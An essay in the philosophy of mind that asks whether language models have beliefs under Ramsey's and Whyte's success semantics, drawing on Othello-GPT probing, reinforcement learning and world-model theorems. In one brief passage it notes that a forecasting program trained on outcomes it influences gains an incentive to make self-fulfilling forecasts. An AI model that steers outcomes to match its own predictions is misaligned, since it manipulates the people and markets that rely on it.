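# Do language models have beliefs if beliefs are defined by successful action?

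## What does success semantics say a belief is?

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what gives a belief its content, such as what makes a state the belief that there is water in the flask rather than the belief that it is raining. On this theory, a belief's truth condition, the way the world has to be for the belief to be true, is whatever guarantees the success of the actions based on it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1927, and J. T. Whyte developed it into a general theory in 1990. Philosophers have mostly debated it with people and animals in mind. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a difficult new case because they produce sentences that read like expressions of belief and, at first sight, do nothing else.

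In his half of *Facts and Propositions*, a 1927 symposium with Moore, Ramsey imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it has this habit. Ramsey suggested that the habit is connected with poison in particular because avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if, and only if, they really are poisonous. Avoiding them spares the chicken an illness if they are poisonous, but makes it miss a meal if they are harmless. So he thought that "any actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" might count as a belief that p.

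The proposal allows for false beliefs, as any account of belief must. A chicken that avoids harmless caterpillars is doing what would be useful if they were poisonous, so it believes, falsely, that they are poisonous. The proposal also doesn't imply that every comforting belief is true. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, warn against reading it as a definition of truth. Ramsey thought truth needed hardly any defining, because to call it true that Caesar was murdered is just to say that Caesar was murdered. He thought it was harder to explain what makes a mental state the judgment that Caesar was murdered, and usefulness is part of that explanation.

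### Whyte's principle

While the chicken has only one habit, a person may act on the same belief in many ways, depending on what she wants. Whyte therefore added desires to the account and extended it to every belief. According to his principle, which Nanay (2012) quotes in *Success semantics* before attacking it, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire, the action that the belief and desire would together cause will fulfill that desire.

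An example from *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) illustrates the steps. Suppose we want to know the content of a walker's inner state.

1. She has a desire, to quench her thirst.
2. The state and the desire together cause an action: she lifts her flask and drinks.
3. The action achieves what it was for if there is water in the flask. That is its success condition.
4. By Whyte's principle the success condition of the action is the truth condition of the state. She believes that there is water in the flask.

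If the flask is empty, she stays thirsty, and her belief is false. Suppose she instead wants to put out a campfire. The same belief leads her to pour the flask over the embers. She wants a different result, but getting it still requires that there be water in the flask. Dokic and Engel insist that a belief's truth condition is what has to hold in the world for her to succeed, whichever desire she acts on. It is not the result of any action, since results vary with the desire.

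They also count the actions a belief would lead to, not only those it does lead to, so one lucky success does not make a belief true. González de Prado Salas gives the example of a traveller who wants to catch the four o'clock train, wrongly believes that it leaves at five, and wears a watch that runs an hour fast. The traveller catches the train, but the same false belief would make other plans fail, such as telling a friend with an accurate watch when to come to the station.

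Success semantics needs desires because a movement by itself neither succeeds nor fails. Suppose the walker tips up her flask to show a companion that it is empty. She might make the same movement to pour water on the fire, but here she succeeds only if nothing comes out. Which outcome counts as success depends on what she wanted. Ramsey could leave desires out because it is clear enough what is good for a chicken. Whyte could not, so he has to explain what makes a desire a desire for water without appealing to the beliefs that desires were supposed to explain.

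The principle also gives a tidy description of mistakes. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, a thesis written in the theory's defence, has someone meet a cat on a dark night, take it for a dog and offer it dog food in the hope of pleasing it. The offer would have pleased the animal if it had been a dog. It is a cat. The belief is false because the condition under which the behaviour would have worked does not obtain, and nothing more mysterious than that needs to go on. (The principle is about outright belief. Degrees of confidence need separate treatment.)

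### Several actions for one belief

The flask example is slightly simplified, because the walker also has to believe that the thing in her hand is her flask, that it opens at the top and that water relieves thirst. If any of these beliefs is false, she may fail even though there is water in the flask. Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, complains that an agent who has got one fact right may still have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head". A single action can therefore settle at most the combined content of a group of beliefs, not the content of each one.

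The usual reply is to look at several actions that share a belief. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations. Shojaeenejad's example is the belief that the shop near my home is a bakery. Two of the rows below follow his thesis, and the third adds another action of the same kind.

| Desire | Other beliefs at work | Action | What has to hold for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have some bread | The shop is open now; a loaf costs about $3; I have $3 | Go in and buy a loaf | The shop is a bakery, it is open, and the money is enough |
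| To learn a bread recipe | A friend works in the shop; people who work in bakeries know recipes | Ring the friend | The shop is a bakery, the friend works there, and bakery staff know recipes |
| To meet a visitor | The visitor is waiting at the local bakery; there is only one | Go and stand at the shop's door | The shop is a bakery, the visitor is at the bakery, and there is no other |

Each row is like an equation with several unknowns. From the first row, we can learn that three or four beliefs are jointly true in a certain situation, but not which belief corresponds to which part of it. Across all the rows, the condition that the shop is a bakery appears in the last column every time, and only one belief contributes to the action every time, so the content of that belief is that the shop is a bakery. We can isolate the content of the belief that the shop is open in the same way, by looking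 at the other things it would lead me to do.

This seems circular, because to use the first row we need to know already what the other beliefs in it are. Shojaeenejad answers with a technique that philosophers name after Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. We write down the entire pattern at once, with blanks where the beliefs go: there are states such that this one, with these others and this desire, would cause certain behaviour, which would succeed in certain circumstances, and so on through all the rows. The pattern determines the contents of all the beliefs together, as simultaneous equations determine the values of x and y. The belief that the shop is a bakery is whichever state fills one particular blank.

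Whyte thought the method could also be applied to the concepts that make up beliefs. If the truth conditions of all the beliefs that involve a concept have exactly one thing in common, then the concept refers to that thing. This would be a valuable result, because it would let us derive what a single word stands for from successful action.

But the method works only on a creature that would do many different things because of one belief. Shojaeenejad counts this as a merit, since it explains why a tree ring or a bacterium cannot be mistaken about anything, because neither has beliefs and desires that combine in new ways. This requirement also means that the fewer things a system can do, the less definite its beliefs will be.

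### Obstacles

An action can fail even when every belief behind it is true. Suppose the flask has a hole that the walker doesn't know about. She correctly believes that she poured water into it, and everything else she acts on is also true, but she stays thirsty. If true beliefs guarantee success, every failure must involve a false belief, and hers does not. In 1994 Robert Brandom used such cases to object to the whole theory. In his words, quoted by Dokic and Engel, "ignorance is no less a threat than error". Blackburn later pressed the same point.

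There are many such cases. The glass might be glued to the table, or the cookies might be in the cupboard, as I thought, but the cupboard is locked. John Perry pointed out that reaching for a glass of water works only where gravity is roughly as strong as it is on Earth. On the Moon, the water might end up in my face. Yet it would be odd to say that everyone who has picked up a glass has a belief about gravity.

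Whyte accepted something close to that. He argued that nobody acts without believing that no physical obstacle stands in the way, and he called this a no-impediment belief. The walker with the leaking flask had one and it was false, so her failure does trace back to a false belief. In a later version, the belief is conditional: if my other beliefs are true and I do this, I will get what I want.

Nanay sees a problem with either way Whyte could define a no-impediment belief. If it is a belief that people need in order to act, there is little reason to think they have it. I would not walk to the cupboard if I believed it was locked, but I may have no view about whether it is locked. People also try things that they expect may fail. They need only believe that the action might succeed, and the truth of that belief does not guarantee success. If we instead define a no-impediment belief as whatever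 we must add to a person's other beliefs to make success certain, then truth guarantees success only by definition, and the theory is empty.

The part about motivation is hard to answer, since people can try a door while half expecting to find it locked. The charge of emptiness is weaker. González de Prado Salas, a critic of the theory, thinks that Nanay and Brandom make this charge too quickly. Even if adding a no-impediment belief makes each row of a table like the one above trivially true, we may still learn something by comparing the rows.

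Dokic and Engel's proposed solution is that most of the beliefs that rule out obstacles are implicit. The agent hasn't formed them, but her experience of acting would justify her in doing so. Someone drinking from a glass, for example, is in a position to know that it isn't glued down. González de Prado Salas replies that acting justifies the belief that there was no obstacle only when the action succeeds. The theory needs the agent to have this belief when the action fails, because it explains failure by a false belief.

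He then grants the defenders' assumption that agents somehow represent the absence of every possible obstacle, and asks whether we can still separate one belief from all the rest. His example is the belief that the water in the pot is boiling.

- It leads me to put fresh pasta in. This fails if the pasta is rotten, so "the pasta is not rotten" has got mixed into the success condition.
- To filter that out we compare a different action, using the water to set a thermometer to 100 °C. Rotten pasta is no obstacle to that. Salt in the water is, because it raises the boiling point, but salt does the pasta no harm.
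- So far the comparison is working. But very low air pressure spoils both actions, and so does somebody who knocks over the pot a second later.

However many actions we add, we can't rule out a further obstacle that they all share, such as a wizard's spell that blocks exactly the things I would do because of this belief. Real agents also would do only a limited number of things because of a given belief, and a small child would do only a few. A person in the eleventh century had definite beliefs about chairs but no plans for using one without gravity.

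### Nanay's retreat, and whether it helps

Nanay concludes that Whyte was wrong to apply the theory to all beliefs and to require that true beliefs guarantee success. He applies it only to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately precede and guide a bodily action. To pick up an apple, for example, I have to represent its location, size and rough weight, or my hand will go to the wrong place with the wrong grip. Getting these right doesn't guarantee success, since the apple might explode, but it makes success more likely. Nanay claims that this is true whatever else is going on in my mind.

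Nanay denies that these states are beliefs, citing a demonstration found in science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left and try to throw a ball into a basket. They miss at first but hit it after some practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn the throw. During this relearning, their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same, and so does the way it looks to them. Something that guides the throwing arm changes, and Nanay argues that it therefore cannot be a belief.

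This retreat has a serious drawback because it leaves the belief about the flask that we began with outside the theory. Nanay acknowledges that the account does not explain how states other than pragmatic representations get their content, which he treats as a separate question.

González de Prado Salas doubts that it works even for the simple states. A frog might represent a fly as being at a certain spot and shoot its tongue there. The shot is more likely to succeed if the fly is at that spot than if it could be anywhere in the universe. But the same is true if the fly is somewhere in the Northern hemisphere, assuming the frog lives there, or at a second spot slightly to the right, because tongues sometimes stray. Choosing the condition that raises the chance of success the most doesn't help, because that condition would again include the absence of obstacles, such as a gust of wind or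 a falling leaf, which is plainly more than the frog represents.

Shojaeenejad proposes combining the two approaches by starting from whole sets of beliefs, as Whyte did, and requiring only that their truth make success more likely. The frog is a problem for this version too, because too many conditions make success more likely. Blackburn starts from successful actions instead. He doesn't require truth to guarantee success, but he holds that when an action succeeds, and not by accident, we explain the success partly by the thing the agent was representing. González de Prado Salas claims to refute the other versions but only raises doubts about this one. A bird's success in catching an insect depends on the state of the air as well as on the insect, and which one we mention seems to depend on our interests.

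The argument shows that success alone will not give every belief one exact content with nothing left over. But the leftovers are conditions such as a pot not being spilt or a wizard being absent, and other theories have them too. González de Prado Salas finds similar trouble in theories that derive content from what natural selection favoured and in theories that derive it from what a state regularly occurs with, so these obstacles give us no reason to prefer those theories. One could still reasonably think that successful action fixes what a belief is about to a fair approximation, and that the approximation improves with the range of things the believer can do. This theory is weaker than Whyte's but still strong enough to rule some systems out.

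### Beliefs expressed in words

Nanay presents the retreat as a return to Ramsey, citing the passage directly after the chicken example. There Ramsey turned from the chicken's kind of belief to beliefs "expressed in words", or in images or other symbols, which people consciously assert or deny. Nanay takes him to have claimed that the analysis should not extend to these. But in the 1927 text Ramsey wrote only that he did not mean to belittle the chicken's kind of belief and that it was not what he wished to discuss. He did not rule out extending the analysis.

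Ramsey's account of verbal belief differs from his caterpillar example. To believe something in this sense is to have words, spoken or imagined, joined in the right way and accompanied by a feeling of belief. He took for granted how a name comes to mean an object, remarking that a student of chess gains nothing by discussing the atoms in the chessmen.

Ramsey returns to behaviour when he discusses the word "not". He wanted to know why disbelieving that it is raining is the same attitude as believing that it is not raining, when one involves a feeling of disbelief towards one sentence and the other a feeling of belief towards a different sentence. He answered that the two share many of their causes and effects. For example, either will lead a person to leave the umbrella at home. By the end of the paper he had generalised this into the doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is to be defined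 by the actions to which asserting it would lead, or more vaguely by its possible causes and effects. He wrote that he felt certain of this, "but of nothing more definite."

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), Ramsey understood both kinds of belief through their connection with action, and in 1929 he described a belief as a map by which we steer. That reading is probably right, but his two remarks of 1927 lead to different conclusions about a system that has only words. If we apply what he said about the chicken, such a system has no beliefs until somebody finds something it does that is useful if, and only if, p. If we follow the closing pages, its sentences could have meaning through what asserting them leads to. But Ramsey was thinking of speakers who also eat, walk and carry umbrellas, so he had no need to ask what would follow if a speaker only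 spoke.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the text is finished.

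The numbers start out more or less random, and pretraining sets them. Developers gather an enormous quantity of text from web pages, books and computer code. At each point in the text, the model gives its probabilities for the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next token would have got a higher probability. This happens trillions of times. The resulting pretrained model continues text. If somebody types in a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as an exam paper would.

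To turn this into a chat model, which answers its users, developers usually start by training it further to predict text, this time from good example conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the system produces its own text instead of imitating existing text. Each output receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the system's parameters to make the kind of output that earned a high reward more probable. The system's policy is the whole rule that takes it from what it has read to what it writes next. The reward can come from two main sources, and the choice between them makes a large difference.

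One source of reward is human ratings. People mark which of two or more answers to the same question they prefer. Since nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, developers train a second model to predict these preferences and use its predictions as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The other source of reward is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, writes a program that has to pass a set of tests, or submits a proof to a proof checker. It may produce thousands of tokens of working first. The reward is high if the result passes and low if it doesn't. Engineers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

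Developers combine and repeat these stages and add others, and the process differs between companies. Every stage adjusts the same set of numbers in the model. A chat model is therefore the pretrained model with further changes, and later training starts from whatever inner states the model developed by learning to predict.

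## Why does the theory suit a game-playing program better than a text predictor?

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train programs that act, such as those that play games or steer robots, long before they used it on chat models. Such a program runs in a loop.

1. It receives an observation, such as a camera image or the position of the pieces on a board.
2. The observation changes its internal state, which may also carry traces of earlier observations.
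3. Its policy takes this state and produces an action.
4. The action changes the environment, and so changes what the program will observe next.
5. The environment returns a reward, which may be zero on most steps.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards in order and the discount γ is a little below 1. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes this as a weaker form of learning from correct answers, because the reward shows only how well the program is doing, not which action would have been right. The data the program can learn from also depends on its actions, as *AIXIjs* (2017) points out. For example, a program that never opens a door gets no data about what is behind it.

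Suppose such a program faces two doors. The right-hand door always has a crumb behind it, worth a reward of 2 on the first step. The left-hand door opens on a longer passage that sometimes has food at the end, worth 10 on the third step. With γ = 0.9, going left returns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 if the food is there and 0 if it isn't, while going right always returns 2. A bell sometimes rings before the program reaches the doors. The food is there four times in five if the bell has rung, and one time in ten if it hasn't.

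The bell has stopped by the time the program has to choose, so it helps only if some internal state, M, stays on after the ringing. Going left when M is on earns an average of 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48, more than the 2 from going right. When M is off, going left would earn an average of only 0.81, so the right door is better. Training will therefore tend to produce a program in which M causes it to go left.

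Under Whyte's principle, the content of M is that there is food behind the left door, even though M comes on whenever the bell rings. The principle identifies the content with the success condition of the action, and going left works better than going right if, and only if, the food is there. The bell can ring without that condition being met. On one trial in five after the bell, the program goes left and finds nothing, so M is false on those trials.

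If the program has only this habit, M's content is as unclear as that of the chicken's belief in Ramsey's example, because a jammed door would make the action fail just as missing food would. We can narrow the content down by giving the program another task. On some trials it stands at a lever that sends a cart into the left room through a hatch at the back, and it is rewarded if the cart returns with food. If M also makes the program pull the lever, a jammed door would make only the original action fail, while missing food would make both fail.

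### One step of pretraining

Suppose a language model in pretraining is given the text "The food is behind the". It assigns a probability of 0.5 to "right" and 0.2 to "left", and spreads the rest over other tokens. In the corpus, the next token is "left". The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to this token, so here it is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the model had assigned 0.6 to "left", the loss would have been about 0.51.

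The next input is "The food is behind the left". Even if the model had predicted "right", the input would have been the same, because nobody writes the model's prediction into the text to see what would follow. In practice the computer works out the predictions for every position in a passage at once, which is possible only because no input depends on an earlier prediction.

The model still has most of the loop, with an input, an internal state, an output and a number that measures how well it did. It lacks step 4, in which the action changes the environment. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, write that in pretraining a model "never sees the consequences of its outputs", and so has no incentive to take account of them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same point but adds that a corpus may contain text influenced by the model's close predecessors.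 Even then, the model's own predictions don't affect the text it learns from.

This is a problem for success semantics because the theory defines a state's content by what an action brings about. When the walker lifts her flask, water either reaches her mouth or doesn't. But when a pretrained model gives "left" a probability of 0.2, nothing follows that depends on there being food behind the left door. We could still count an accurate prediction as a success in itself, but then we would have to ask what the states that produced it are about. The talk abstract *Does anything matter to an LLM?* treats this difficulty as general, claiming that a naturalistic theory of meaning needs agents that can both succeed and fail.

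### AlphaZero and Othello-GPT

Board games allow a cleaner comparison, since researchers have trained both kinds of system on them. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go and got better at winning by playing against itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a similar engine, Leela Chess Zero, internally represents the best moves further ahead in some positions, and that its choice of the next move depends on these representations. The purpose of such a representation is easy to identify. If it leads the engine to sacrifice its queen because a rook can then deliver checkmate, the sacrifice works only if the rook can in fact do so.

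Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on games of Othello, in which two players put discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers wrote out 20 million games of random legal moves as lists of squares and trained the model to predict the next square in each list. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board.

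After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the model without any games that began with it. On games that did begin with that move, the copy's top prediction was illegal in only 0.02% of cases.

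To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, the researchers trained probes. A probe is a small separate program that predicts some fact from the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Their best probe classified each square as empty, black or white, and was wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network.

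A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then let the model finish its computation and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and extra moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach.

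Later work supports the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. But Othello-GPT seems to work out the position partly from many local rules, whereas a person would learn one rule for trapping discs and apply it anywhere on the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short rules about particular squares describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had already found a neuron that follows such a rule. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

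This patchwork doesn't matter much for success semantics, which defines a belief by what it leads to and not by how the system arrived at it. It matters more what the system uses the encoded board for.

| | AlphaZero | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from | Games it plays against itself | Lists of random legal moves |
| What happens to its output in training | The move changes the position it faces next | The algorithm compares it with the next move on the list |
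| What training favours | Winning | A high probability for the listed move |
| Best output when ten moves are legal | The move most likely to win | A probability of 1/10 for each |

Othello-GPT was trained on random games, so no legal move is better than another for it. We could let it play and count each legal move as a success. A state that encodes a black disc on E6 would then help it succeed only if there were a black disc on E6, and we could apply Whyte's principle. But we would have supplied the purpose ourselves, since its predictions in training never placed a disc on a board.

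Li and colleagues also trained a version on games by expert players, which is a harder case. Its predictions depended on many squares that don't affect whether a move is legal, as a good player's choices would, so it had evidently learned something about strategy. But when an expert blundered, training rewarded the model for giving the blunder a high probability. A model can therefore represent what helps a player win even though winning has never counted as success for the model.

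Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use Othello-GPT as part of their case that language models represent the world. They think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether the models have them. The Othello-GPT experiments support separating representation from belief. They show that a state inside the model encodes the board and affects the output, but success semantics requires more than that for belief.

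### What success at many goals requires

Whyte's principle goes from truth to success. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that goes the other way, from success at many goals to an accurate model of the environment. It rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe completely, and at least two actions. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with some probability P, which never changes. Every state is reachable from every other.
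- The agent is a policy that takes a goal as well as the history so far. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences.
- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If all this holds, we can calculate every P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Suppose that P is 0.75 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible. The error is then at most about 0.20 if the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, and at most about 0.065 if it can handle goals with 101.

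The proof relies on giving the agent choices that resemble bets. Suppose that pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability. We ask the agent to make the door open either at most r times in 100 pushes or more than r times, and see which it pursues. When r is small, a perfect agent pursues "more than r". As we raise r, it switches to "at most r" near the expected number of openings. If it switches at about 75, the probability that a push opens the door is about 0.75.

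This is close to the method of reading beliefs off actions across many desires, with an exact limit on the error. But the theorem recovers the true probabilities, and a theory of belief has to allow for false beliefs. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes only that the agent acts almost as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this variant presupposes that the agent has a model. They also warn that the theorem doesn't establish what the agent knows, or that it uses the model in its policy, for example to plan.

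A pure text predictor doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. Nobody gives it goals, and its outputs don't move the corpus from one state to another, so it has no success rate to compare with the best possible one. It contains a predictive model of text only because its developers trained it to predict text, not because it acts successfully.

A text predictor differs from a short-sighted agent, even though training scores it one token at a time. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only goals it can reach with its next action, we can learn nothing from its choices about the probabilities of different outcomes. Such an agent outputs only a choice, while a predictor outputs probabilities, although they are probabilities of words.

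The theorem applies however the agent was trained. If a text predictor controlled a robot and succeeded at enough long tasks, it would have to contain a model of the robot's surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, as any real robot does, and to less general agents.

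### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This excludes things that have an effect without trying to. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

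Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will then go left, because it chooses a direction based on where that direction takes it.

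A predictor that learned from fixed answers fails this test. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that such a system keeps predicting as if its predictions had no effect on the outcome, even if they start to have one after its release. Systems that go on learning from outcomes they influence are an exception. If traders act on a program's forecasts of share prices, and the program learns from the resulting prices, it has an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. In ordinary pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect the text it learns from.

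But most game-playing programs fail the test too, once their training is over. If we moved the food to the right-hand room whenever the bell rang, the trained two-door program would keep choosing the left door. Kenton and colleagues give the similar example of a thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. They conclude that the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't. A chicken can pass because it keeps learning, and may go back to eating caterpillars if they turn out to be harmless.

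So the test separates two ways of training. If chess moves had different effects, AlphaZero's training would produce different moves. If the rules of Othello changed, Othello-GPT's predictions would change only after someone had made new lists of games, because the change would come from the training targets and not from the effects of its own outputs.

### Learning to act from records

We worked out the content of M by treating the reward as though it were what the program wanted. But a reward is a number that the training algorithm uses, and the finished program may never receive it, so it is not yet a desire. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, repeat the complaint that reinforcement learning has a detailed formal account of environments but none of agents.

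We can't fill the gap just by finding a goal that fits what a system does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that any system with inputs and outputs behaves optimally for some goal in some imagined environment. The goal may be trivial, such as one that is met whatever the system does. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they doubt that behaviour alone can separate agents from other things. We could therefore describe a pretrained model as aiming at accurate predictions, but the fact that this description fits is weak evidence that the model aims at anything.

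The contrast between acting and predicting is also less sharp when a program learns to act from recordings. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) notes that pretraining resembles behavioural cloning, in which a program learns a policy by imitating recorded actions. We could train a two-door program this way on recordings of an expert, and its choices would open real doors only after training. Richens and colleagues also trained the agent in their experiments on recordings, in this case of random actions, and could still recover a fairly accurate model of its environment from its choices.

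Whyte's principle concerns the actions that a belief and a desire would cause, regardless of how the believer learned. A cloned program can therefore have states with success conditions as soon as somebody lets it act. Likewise, the absence of consequences in pretraining doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs later, when it generates text and each token it produces becomes part of its next input. That absence does mean that pretraining hasn't selected the model's states for making actions succeed.

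That difference leads to characteristic mistakes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that a model that can predict an expert usually isn't as capable an agent as the expert. Suppose our expert could see where the food was. A step to the left in the recordings is then good evidence that the food is on the left. A clone that can't see the food may step left by chance, treat that step as though the expert had taken it, and continue with unfounded confidence. The paper calls this an auto-suggestive delusion and argues that further training on the model's own outputs can correct it.

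Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a related change in real language models. They measured how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. A pretrained model spreads them almost equally widely whether it is reading its own text or another model's. Chat models are much more certain when they continue their own answers, which suggests that they register in some way that the text is theirs. In one family of models, though, this effect appeared right after training on example conversations, before any reinforcement learning. So a model can come to treat its own outputs differently without learning from their consequences.

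## If success is predicting text, are the beliefs about text or about the world?

Suppose that an accurate prediction is a success and that a pretrained model wants to make accurate predictions. The model reads "The capital of Australia is", and some internal state leads it to give "Canberra" a high probability. This succeeds if the next token is "Canberra" (treating the name as one token). Success depends on which word comes next, so by Whyte's principle the state has text content, meaning that it is about which words come next. The alternative is world content, meaning that the state is about the things the words describe, in this case a city and a government.

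Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that if a language model has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens in its training data, and if it has any intentions, it intends to predict the missing token. One of their reasons is that the model learns only to predict. Another is that the model never receives words, because a program first replaces each token with an ID number. The same kind of network can learn from amino acid sequences or brain scans, so nothing inside it marks the numbers as standing for language. They add that "bat" gets the same number whether the writer meant the animal or the piece of sports equipment.

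The point about "bat" is weak, and less serious than the point about training, because it concerns only the input. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of the network adjusts a token's activations based on the tokens before it, so "bat" can have different activations after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket.

### Moving the capital

Suppose that when the phrase "The capital of Australia is" occurs in a text, the next word is "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time. If a model has no other information, its best prediction is to give these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The 0.2 is an accurate estimate of how often writers get the capital wrong, and it doesn't have to reflect any doubt about which city is the capital. Somebody who knew for certain that it was Canberra would make the same prediction.

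Suppose that the Australian government moves to Melbourne overnight and every text stays the same. The model's predictions are as good as before. Suppose instead that the government stays where it is, but 80% of the texts now give "Sydney" as the capital. The same predictions now do badly. So the fact about the capital is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, while the fact about the texts is both. On Ramsey's test, the state is therefore about the texts.

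By the same reasoning, the two-door program's state M was about food, not the bell. Suppose a keeper puts the food behind the left door. The keeper's visit causes the food to be there, just as the location of the capital causes people to write "Canberra". But going left succeeds because the food is there, no matter how it got there.

### One state behind many predictions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could be a means to predicting words. Some grasp of physics, for instance, would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet humans keep track of the truth, at least about some things. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription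 fallacy" for the inference that, because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers content directly from the training objective, but it doesn't yet answer the Canberra argument, which relied on what the predictions require to succeed. That argument was based on only one phrase, though, and we usually find the content of a belief by comparing several actions that involve the same belief. Suppose the same internal state contributes to all of the following predictions.

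| Text so far | Good prediction | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| An answer key: "14. Capital of Australia:" | "Canberra", almost certainly | Canberra is the capital, and whoever wrote the key checked it |
| A careless forum post: "everyone knows the capital of australia is" | "Canberra" or "Sydney", about equally | Canberra is the capital, and half of such posters confuse it with the largest city |
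| A map caption: "The star marks the national capital," | "Canberra" | Canberra is the capital, and the mapmaker put the star in the right place |
| A novel: "She flew to Australia and took a taxi to her country's embassy in" | "Canberra" | Canberra is the capital, and countries put their embassies in capitals |

Each prediction depends on the fact about the capital and on something else, usually how reliable the writer is. The fact is common to all the predictions, so it seems to be the content of the state they share. This is the strongest argument that a pretrained model's beliefs are about the world.

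It requires real models to have shared states of this kind, rather than a separate habit for each sort of text. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, gives a general reason to expect them: most models can memorize only a small part of their training data, so they must predict the rest some other way. Storing facts separately from the reliability of writers would save a lot of room. With 10,000 facts and 50 kinds of writer, a model would need 500,000 habits to cover every combination, but only 10,050 items if it stored each fact and each kind of writer once.

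Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how a very small model can learn this division. Each training sequence consisted of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In some sequences both attributes were correct, and in the others the researchers drew both at random.

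Suppose that 80% of the sequences are correct. A model that ignores the first half of a sequence can give "British" a probability of only about 0.8. If it uses the first half, it can give "British" a probability close to 1 after "Paris", and it should spread its probabilities over all the attributes after "Rome". The networks first memorized which attribute belonged to which subject. Later in training, their activations also came to separate correct sequences from incorrect ones, so they had learned both some facts and when to rely on them.

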